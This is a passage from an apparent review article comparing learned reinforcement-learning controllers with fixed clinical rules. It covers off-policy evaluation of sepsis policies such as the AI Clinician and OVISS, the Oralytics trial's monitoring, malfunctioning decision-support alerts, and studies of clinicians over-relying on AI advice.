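Without such a limit, learned controllers can change doses abruptly. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) explains that vasopressor doses should change gradually, but a policy may not do this if it considers only the patient's current state. Jia and colleagues trained a policy on US hospital records and compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done for 2,160 other patients. The policy recommended at least one jump between no vasopressor and the highest of five dose levels, in either direction, for 756 patients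 (35%). Clinicians had made such a jump for 57 (2.6%).

The researchers then retrained the policy with information about the previous dose and a penalty for the largest jumps. The number of patients with a jump fell to 170 (7.9%), still three times the clinicians' figure. The retrained policy also recommended vasopressors 24% of the time instead of 38%, so the changes affected more than the jumps. No patient received the recommended doses, so the study can't show whether the new policy would have been safer.

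A fixed gate would have prevented these jumps in all 170 patients, but it would also have blocked those that clinicians made in 57 patients, perhaps for good reasons. Clinicians would need a way to override the gate, and it would also need limits on the doses themselves. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes a related project in which clinicians listed unquestionably dangerous treatments, such as giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much.

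A gate can limit either kind of controller to small steps, so small steps alone are not a reason to prefer rules. Rules have an advantage when clinicians need to know why a change happened. For example, the insulin rule raises the dose because fasting glucose is above the target. When a learned controller makes the spider hairier, a therapist can see the change and reverse it, but may not be able to find out why the controller changed the spider's hair rather than its size.

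Rules also have an advantage when a treatment has no clear list of settings. A developer can change one sentence in a scripted chatbot and leave the rest alone. A language model that writes its own replies can change the topic, tone and advice in a single message, and a gate can't limit it to changing one of these unless each can be measured reliably.

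## Testing a learned policy before and during use

Limiting step size can stop a learned controller from making abrupt changes, but it doesn't test whether patients would do better under the controller's policy. Treating patients with the policy would test this, but could harm them if the policy is bad. Developers therefore usually begin with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of care given under a different policy, normally the clinicians' own decisions, to estimate how the new one would perform.

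### Estimating a policy's value from old records

The basic method is *importance sampling*. It gives each past patient a weight that depends on how well their treatment matches the new policy, then averages the weighted outcomes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=1}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_b(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}$$

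Here $N$ is the number of patients, $R_n$ is patient $n$'s total reward, and $T_n$ is the number of decisions about that patient. The numerator of each fraction is the probability that the new policy, $\pi_e$, would choose the action the patient received, and the denominator is the probability that the clinicians' policy, $\pi_b$, would choose it. The weight $w_n$ is the product of the fractions for all the decisions about patient $n$.

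This works well for a single decision. Suppose clinicians tossed a coin to choose between drugs A and B for 1,000 patients, and the new policy always gives A. The 500 patients who got A have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the others have a weight of 0. If 400 of those 500 survived, the estimated survival rate is 2 × 400/1,000, or 80%.

With 20 decisions, a record counts only if the coin happened to agree with the new policy every time:

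| Decisions per patient | Chance that a record matches | Expected matches in 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 98 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1 |

There is about a 91% chance that none of the 100,000 records matches all 20 decisions, in which case the estimated survival rate is zero. If one record matches and that patient survived, the estimate is 1,048,576/100,000, or about 1,049%. These absurd estimates would average out to the true rate over an endless number of such sets of records, but a hospital has only one.

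Clinicians don't choose treatments at random, so a policy that often agrees with them will match more records, but even then very few may be usable. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned sepsis policy that made a decision every four hours, using the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had treatment that matched the policy throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

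### The usual remedies and their assumptions

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps an estimated survival rate between 0 and 100%. But if only one record matches the policy, that patient's survival or death determines the whole estimate. The method can also be biased. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted method to compare several sepsis policies, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

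Another remedy weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in diabetes, where glucose readings can provide rewards all day, but much less in sepsis if the only reward is for survival at the end.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* resembles Q-learning, but it uses the value of the action that the new policy would take in the next state instead of the value of the best action there. It can therefore combine single steps from many patients' records and doesn't need whole sequences to match. However, it assumes that the state contains everything relevant from the patient's history and that the chosen type of model can represent the true values.

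Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights to make the estimate less variable. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that they still depend on how many patients effectively remain after weighting. In the sepsis test, they also inherited the model's overly optimistic estimates.

Developers can also make the policy easier to evaluate by keeping it close to current practice or having it offer several options for a clinician to choose from. More records then match the policy's recommendations, but the policy has less room to improve on what clinicians already do.

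All of these remedies assume that clinicians sometimes chose the new policy's actions for similar patients, and that the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave less fluid to patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, the smaller dose would appear to have caused deaths that were due to frailty. No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such factor, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

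### The AI Clinician

The best-known example of these problems is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The researchers trained it on records from 17,083 admissions, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours, the software placed the patient in one of 750 states. It could recommend 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

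The researchers built 500 versions of the policy and chose the one with the best lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They then tested it on records from 79,073 admissions at other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome. Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

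If later rewards count in full, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die. Of the test patients, 16.4% had died in hospital. The estimate was reason enough for caution because it implied that the policy might halve deaths from a disease for which new treatments had repeatedly failed in trials.

The lower death rate among patients with matching doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a learned policy, but also for one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends low doses will seem to agree with the care that survivors received. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers co-wrote that paper, which appeared a few months before the AI Clinician paper.

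In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that giving no drugs also scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 versions. They rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They partly blamed the evaluation method, because a patient who died despite good care counted against the clinicians but had almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have acted differently.

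They also criticized the four-hour periods. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it. The averaged record then shows normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the software may learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system without the original code, and they used sicker patients and one-hour periods, so their version doesn't prove how the original would have treated the same patient. But their objections to the evaluation don't depend on the rebuilt system. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues later published more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2019).

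### When to start vasopressin

Later researchers have studied the narrower question of when to give vasopressin for septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with another vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may then add vasopressin, but randomized trials offer little guidance on the timing. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes OVISS, a study in which researchers trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then evaluated it on records of other patients, including 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

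In those outside hospitals, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. The policy would also have started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was lower, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment was similar to the policy's recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

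OVISS was a better study than the AI Clinician's in some ways, because it considered only one yes-or-no decision, used hourly data and adjusted for recorded differences between patients. But its central comparison was still between patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy and patients whose doctors didn't. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the records lacked important information, such as whether patients got the right antibiotics promptly. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with a difference of about 46% in the likelihood of both treatment and death. The benefit was also larger than randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest. In those trials, the pooled risk of death was 5% lower, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

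The learned policy in OVISS was also tested against weak rules, as PEARL's was. One rule started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7, whereas Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a more realistic threshold. A critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* warned that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* nevertheless cites the findings as support for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend, though it calls the best timing uncertain.

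Randomized trials can test the advice to start vasopressin early. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between recommending vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not reduce mortality.

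That counts against starting vasopressin earlier as a general recommendation, which was the main practical message of OVISS. It doesn't settle whether the learned policy works, because the policy picks a time for each patient and would never have given vasopressin to 13% of them. A trial of the policy would have to assign some patients to its advice, and none of these sepsis studies did.

Recent work on mechanical ventilation has the same limitation. VentPilot, a learned policy for ventilator settings, came out in October 2026 with data from 4,296 adults. Patients whose care more closely matched its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator at a hospital in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) stresses that nobody had assigned those patients to care guided by the policy.

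### Rewards that stand in badly for health

Even a perfect estimate of the reward is useful only if the reward reflects what is good for the patient. OVISS subtracted 20 points for a death, added one point when the norepinephrine dose fell, and gave rewards for other measurements. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards can add up until they outweigh the penalty for a death.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a 20-point penalty for a death after 120 hours is worth $20 \times 0.99^{120} \approx 6$ points at the start, less than seven early dose reductions. Real totals depend on the other rewards too, and the researchers tried different weights, including equal ones. Murray and colleagues recommend another test in which the small rewards can never total more than the penalty for death.

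A reward can also measure how ill patients were before treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. With one version of the reward, which also penalized early deterioration, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.0002).

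Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted disability score of 4 and an actual score of 3, while a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted and actual score of 1. The original reward is higher for the patient with the mild stroke, but the corrected reward is higher for the patient with the severe stroke, who did better than predicted.

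With the corrections, the policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). The original advantage was already tiny, at about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. The correction may have removed some real benefit, but Rhee cautiously estimates that it removed no more than 27%. A standard check for unrecorded factors had found the original result very robust, but it couldn't detect this problem because stroke severity was recorded and affected the result through the reward.

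Rhee also found that the learning algorithms' own estimates of their policies' value were 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q-evaluation. A developer who reports only the algorithm's own estimate may therefore greatly exaggerate the policy's benefit.

### A change of hospital or a change of practice

A policy that suits one group of patients may not suit another. Clinicians started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.14 at the California hospitals where OVISS trained its policy, but at about 0.6 at the Pittsburgh hospitals in the study. When shock began, 19% of the California training patients were on a ventilator, compared with 57% in Pittsburgh. The same norepinephrine dose could therefore reflect a different stage of illness or just a different local habit.

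The association with lower mortality was consistent across the outside data sets, but those records ended by 2020, and practice can change quickly. Rhee's main analysis left out stroke patients admitted before 2018 because a Korean guideline standardized the use of clot-preventing drugs that year. A policy trained on the older records would have learned from treatment patterns that doctors had since abandoned.

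A hospital can watch for such changes by comparing new patients with the training data. If the share of patients on ventilators triples, for example, the hospital could switch the policy off until someone has tested it on the new group. The comparison can catch changes in the recorded data, but not a new treatment or habit that nobody records.

### Exploration at a patient's expense

A policy that learns during use also has to explore, which can mean giving some patients a worse treatment. The salt-reduction app in LowSalt4Life 2 at first withheld a notification on one arrival in five, and people lose little by missing a notification. But withholding a vasopressor from one in five patients with collapsing blood pressure could kill people. Jeter and colleagues call learning by trial and error on such patients unethical.

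When exploration is acceptable, it makes later evaluation much easier. The software sets the probability of each action, so researchers don't have to estimate $\pi_b$ from clinicians' behaviour. Keeping that probability well above zero also limits the weights. If the app withholds a notification 20% of the time, no single decision can multiply a record's weight by more than five. Random choice prevents unrecorded factors, such as how motivated someone looks, from influencing who gets a notification.

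### How the Oralytics trial handled a learning algorithm

Oralytics, the tooth-brushing program, shows how researchers can supervise software that learns during a trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* that US rules for publicly funded trials required them to register the design in advance, so they specified the algorithm beforehand and designed it to run without improvised changes. The policy could change every Sunday, but only by the registered method. Without that restriction, other researchers couldn't have known what treatment the participants received.

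Researchers can try out algorithms in a *digital twin*, a simulation based on data from earlier participants. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends varying the treatment effect, the differences between people and the amount of missing data, then choosing an algorithm that performs well across these conditions. Simulation can reveal a bad algorithm without harming anyone, but only under conditions that researchers thought to include.

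The researchers also decided in advance what Oralytics would do when something failed. Every morning, it prepared a schedule of prompts for each participant covering the next 70 days, although it normally replaced the schedule the next day. It had three fallbacks:

- If the phone didn't receive the new schedule, the app used the last one it had.
- If the software couldn't create a schedule properly, it chose each prompt with a probability of 50%.
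- If data were missing or damaged, the software stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

A coin toss is a reasonable fallback for deciding whether to send a tooth-brushing prompt, because neither sending nor skipping it is dangerous. An insulin pump would need a safe standard dose as its fallback.

Monitoring software checked for faults during the trial. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems into three levels. Red problems threaten participants or the usefulness of the data, such as an unreasonable number of prompts. Yellow problems interfere with learning or personalization, such as missing information about a person's current situation. Both trigger an immediate email to the developers. Green problems only need to be documented so that analysts can allow for them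 later. A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one by giving people a reasonable treatment while the developers repair the fault.

The system caught failed connections and database timeouts, but it couldn't prevent every loss of data. An engineering fault saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis. Some problems, such as sending someone too many prompts in a week, also become visible only after they have happened.

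To investigate a decision later, researchers need to be able to replay it, which requires a record of the inputs, the policy version, the probability of each action and the random draw. Suppose that on Tuesday the software had a 63% chance of sending a prompt and drew 0.41, which is below 0.63, so it sent the prompt. Running Tuesday's policy again with the same inputs and draw should give the same result. If it doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the software has changed. Every version of the policy has to be saved, because an update on Sunday would replace the one that made Tuesday's decision.

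None of this shows that Oralytics improves brushing. Every participant in the trial received the program, so there was no comparison group. The researchers planned a randomized trial as the next phase.

### Checks that a fixed rule also needs

Fixed rules avoid some of these checks but not the most important ones:

| Check | Fixed rule | Locked model | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with current care in patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
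| Fallback for missing or faulty data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records that allow replay | Yes | Yes | Yes, with every version of the policy |
| Monitoring for changes in patients or practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing whether the reward reflects health | No | If developers trained it on a reward | Yes |
| Monitoring of automatic updates | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on exploration | No | No | Yes |

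Off-policy evaluation has the same difficulty with a hand-written rule as with a learned policy. If clinicians chose at random between two options each time, a rule that makes 20 decisions would also match only about one record in a million. But a doctor can read a short rule and reject an obviously dangerous instruction, such as withholding treatment from the sickest patients, without any statistics.

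A fixed threshold is easier to test in ordinary care than a learned policy. Doctors in VASSPR can follow a threshold of 0.1 or 0.4 without new software, while a trial of the OVISS policy would need a computer to collect current data and give advice every hour.

But people can use a rule for years without testing it this way. A program that starts vasopressin whenever the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 would give the same answer every time, and anyone could replay its decisions. That threshold is within the range in current guidelines, but when OVISS appeared in 2025, randomized trials had provided little evidence about the best time to start.

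## Whether clinicians can find the errors in rules

Clinicians can read a fixed rule and catch mistakes in its text, such as a dose ten times too high. Supporters argue that this makes fixed rules safer. But other mistakes become visible only when someone compares the rule with the medical evidence, the local patients or the data the rule receives.

### Eighteen of twenty reflux missions

Sokcare is a Korean phone app for people with recurring acid reflux. Users answer 20 questions about their habits, and fixed rules turn the answers into suggested "missions", from which users choose up to three. The app contains no machine learning, and anyone with the specification can trace a mission back to the answer that produced it. In *A Responsible AI Readiness Framework for Digital Self-Management Platforms*, Kang, Lee and Gim (2026) compared the wording of all 20 missions with published evidence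 and decided that 18 needed revision. Most of the missions claimed more than the evidence supported.

The audit found more fault with the advice than with the if-then logic. A learned controller choosing from the same 20 missions would have given patients the same overstated advice.

Kang and colleagues conclude that a rule can be "understandable yet clinically unvalidated". If a rule suggests an earlier dinner to anyone who often eats late, a clinician can see who will get this advice, but only a study of patients can show whether it reduces reflux. For the same reason, the researchers warn that their count is not evidence about outcomes. A mission might help people even if it is overstated, or do nothing even if it is carefully worded.

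Other auditors might have reached a different number. Kang developed Sokcare, the other two reviewers are coauthors, and the team chose the more conservative interpretation when in doubt. A developer has little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own app, but the paper promotes a framework for finding such faults.

Clinicians who read the rules one by one can also overlook missing rules. Sokcare had no rule for warning signs that need medical attention, such as chest pain, difficulty swallowing or bleeding. It would still have lacked one even if all 20 missions had been perfect. Kang and colleagues recommended keeping the rules, fixing these problems and postponing any use of AI.

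### PEN-FAST in another population

Elkhalifa and colleagues found that PEN-FAST, the penicillin-allergy rule, still had a high negative predictive value in an Asian cohort, but an area under the curve of only 0.66.

The *negative predictive value* is the share of people the rule classifies as low-risk who aren't allergic. The *area under the curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen allergic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen non-allergic one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.66 means the rule ranks such a pair correctly about two times in three.

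The first measure can be high while the second is modest. For example, a hypothetical rule that flags 72% of allergic patients and clears 60% of the others has an area under the curve of 0.66, which is the average of those figures because the rule has only two possible results.

| | 5% of patients allergic | 20% of patients allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic patients among 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Non-allergic patients cleared | 570 | 480 |
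| Allergic patients cleared by mistake | 14 | 56 |
| Negative predictive value | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The negative predictive value in the first column is high mainly because allergy is rare. Declaring every patient non-allergic would give 95%. The high value is reassuring for that cohort, but it may not hold in a clinic where more patients are allergic.

The invented rule also flags 380 of the 950 non-allergic patients in the first column, who would keep a false allergy label for now. Elkhalifa and colleagues point out that such errors are common and harmful but invisible, whereas a reaction in someone wrongly cleared is rare and obvious. Clinicians using the rule would therefore tend to notice its errors only when it wrongly clears someone.

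Elkhalifa and colleagues report that learned models have also performed markedly worse where researchers have tested them with a different record system or in another country. PEN-FAST's questions and points look the same everywhere, so a hospital has to test the rule on its own patients to find out how well it works for them.

### A thyroid alert that stopped working

Software faults can also disable a rule that is medically correct. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid. The software was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't had the test in the past year. It failed gradually:

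1. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099.
2. Nobody updated the alert, which continued to check for code 40.
3. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It didn't work for new patients, whose records had the new code.
4. New patients wouldn't have triggered the alert in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year.
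5. The number of alerts then fell slowly as some patients stopped taking amiodarone and others started.
6. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the software when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The team fixed it the next day.

The fault had gone unnoticed for more than three years. During that time the alert fired 23,519 times instead of the expected 33,293, a shortfall of about 9,774, or 29%. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the alert can fire repeatedly for one person.

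A doctor who read the rule would have found nothing medically wrong with it, and would have spotted the error only if they knew that new prescriptions no longer used code 40. A learned model that used the same codes could have failed in the same way. The rule's simplicity made it easier to repair, since the fix only required adding the new code.

Another alert at the hospital contained an error that any doctor who read the rule could have spotted. The alert reminded staff to order lead tests for two-year-olds, until someone added conditions about sex and smoking status, apparently by accident. The conditions had no values to match, so they were always false, and the alert stayed off for 850 days. It failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times. Evidently nobody was reading the rule. The manual change log listed no edits since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to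 restore backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

A new product can also make an old rule wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't already receiving any. Its list of treatments included varenicline, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved as a tablet to help people stop smoking. In 2021 the agency approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added it to the list. Smokers who used the spray then stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

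Such failures seem to be common, though nobody has a reliable rate. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The sample wasn't representative, and officers who had seen problems may have been more likely to reply. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) found 130 malfunctions in 28 articles.

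### False alarms and overrides

Clinicians notice unwanted alerts much sooner than missing ones. After a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's, the system produced about 859,000 extra alerts, including suggestions that a healthy two-month-old boy have a mammogram. Users reported the problem immediately. In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers said they had found malfunctions through user reports.

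Comments from users can also reveal the cause. One alert recommended monitoring drug levels in patients who used cyclosporine. This monitoring is necessary when patients take the drug after an organ transplant, but not when they use it as eye drops. A clinician who dismissed the alert wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and comments like this led staff to correct the alert.

But clinicians override so many alerts that an override is a weak sign of an error in the rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,500 different alerts interrupted Mayo Clinic staff 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023. Eleven of those alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the others. For drug-allergy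 alerts, Elkhalifa and colleagues cite override rates above 90% and note that prescribers considered most of those overrides appropriate.

The rate depends heavily on how an alert works and whom it targets. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings, 54.2%, and its reminders, 1%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%), and the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

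*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* stresses that an override isn't necessarily careless or unsafe. The alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to ignore it. In these cases, the clinician has correctly found a fault in the rule. But overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians may then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

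Even a sharp rise in overrides may not mean the rule's logic is faulty. In April 2023, Mayo staff began overriding many more alerts about patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Technical staff checked the alert and found no logical errors or recent changes. Interviews revealed that the organization had ended universal masking around then, and that bedside nurses thought infection-control staff should handle the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to those staff instead.

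### Rules too large to read

A rule with $n$ yes-or-no conditions has $2^n$ possible combinations of answers. A committee can approve 64 combinations in about an hour, but the number doubles with every added condition:

| Conditions | Combinations | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | About 1 hour |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | More than 2,000 years |

These figures overstate the problem for simple rules. If software acts only when all 30 conditions are true, a clinician can check the 30 lines without considering the other billion combinations. Rules are much harder to check when their conditions have exceptions or when the result of one rule affects another. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* reports that Partners HealthCare, whose record system Brigham and Women's used, managed more than 7,000 rules, which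 form over 24 million pairs that could conflict.

A computer that tested a million combinations a second could run through all of the roughly one billion combinations of 30 conditions in 18 minutes. Nobody could write down the correct answer for each one, but clinicians can write general requirements, such as "never recommend penicillin to someone with a confirmed allergy", and the computer can look for any combination that breaks them. This is far more thorough than reading the rules, but it finds only errors that violate a requirement somebody thought to write.

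### Tests, owners and firing rates

Wright, Hickman and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author retest existing rules after every related change. These *regression tests* can use invented patients, as the tests for the antibiotic framework do. Running the faulty lead alert on an invented two-year-old with no lead test would have exposed the error on the day of the edit.

Finding the amiodarone fault would have required a more careful test. An invented patient created before November 2009 would still have had amiodarone recorded under code 40, so the alert would have passed the test. The tester would have needed to select amiodarone from the current drug list each time and give the prescription a start date more than a year in the past.

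*Version control* stores every version of a rule with its date, its author and the reason for the change. The Boston investigators wouldn't have needed backup tapes if they'd had a reliable version control system. Sokcare had an incomplete version history, no formal process for returning to an earlier version, and no designated person to maintain the history.

Al Wahsh and colleagues argue that every alert needs an owner who remains responsible for it after release. Mayo's panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognize the isolation alert when overrides of it increased. An owner also needs to know about changes elsewhere that affect the alert. Wright, Hickman and colleagues recommend tools that show which rules a change to a code will affect, and the 2022 paper on drug routes suggests an automatic notice whenever an existing drug becomes available in a new form.

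Hospitals can also monitor how often each alert fires. To estimate the number of missed alerts, Wright, Hickman and colleagues used a linear model that can be written as

$$\hat y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 w_t$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the expected number of firings on day $t$, and $w_t$ is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays. The model allows for a gradual rise in alerts over the years and for quieter weekends. A large gap between the actual and expected numbers is a reason to investigate. When the team graphed all 201 active alerts, they immediately noticed that the lead alert had suddenly stopped firing.

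The slow decline of the amiodarone alert would have been harder to catch. A monitor repeatedly refitted to the latest few months of data could have classified the decline as normal, so it would need an older baseline. Monitoring is also unlikely to find a rule that was wrong from the first day, because the rule's usual firing rate already includes the error.

All of these methods work for a locked model too, though a short rule is easier to repair.

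### Whether seeing a model's workings helps

If clinicians can catch errors by reading a rule, they might also catch them when a learned model shows the reasons for its advice, but the experiments so far are mostly discouraging. The question affects regulation as well as safety, because US law treats some software differently if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

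*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with and without advice from a language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. The answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, such as how plausible the errors were.

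Showing a model's reasons can therefore improve average accuracy without helping people detect errors. If the model is usually right, people will do better by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 240 members of the public who judged used-car prices. Some saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but people followed its advice more when they saw them agree. Seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions.

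Studies of clinicians have found similar problems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The biased advice may account for the whole drop, but the explanations didn't help clinicians recognize the bias. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which teaching doctors about AI didn't eliminate their tendency to defer to it.

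A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that only 6 of 51 studies had tested experimentally how explanations affect safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the images that researchers had deliberately made it misclassify. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to counter overreliance, such as presenting contrasting arguments.

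Experience helps clinicians catch errors, but not enough to make them reliable checkers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the figures can't be applied directly to ordinary practice.

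*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, sometimes seeing only the AI's answers and sometimes also its confidence and the signals behind its decisions. When they used the AI to check finished work, the transparent version improved their performance at identifying individual events by about 30% over the opaque one, though transparency and later checking both took more time. But the researchers measured performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so the professionals could have improved by agreeing with the AI more often, without catching more of its mistakes.

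None of these experiments tested hand-written rules. Clinicians might find errors in rules more easily, because a rule's stated reason is the cause of its output, whereas an explanation of a neural network may be only an approximation. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a set of rules, such as a wrong threshold, a missing exception and an outdated drug code, and counting how many of them clinicians find. Clinicians reading the rules would probably notice the wrong threshold more often than the outdated code, which would look like any other code.

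## What regulators ask of fixed and changing software

Some developers choose fixed rules because they expect regulators to approve them more readily than learned models. They are partly right in the European Union, because the AI Act doesn't cover some hand-written rules. US regulators mostly ask what the software is for and how much harm a mistake or a change could do, whether it uses rules or a learned model.

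### When a change needs a new US submission

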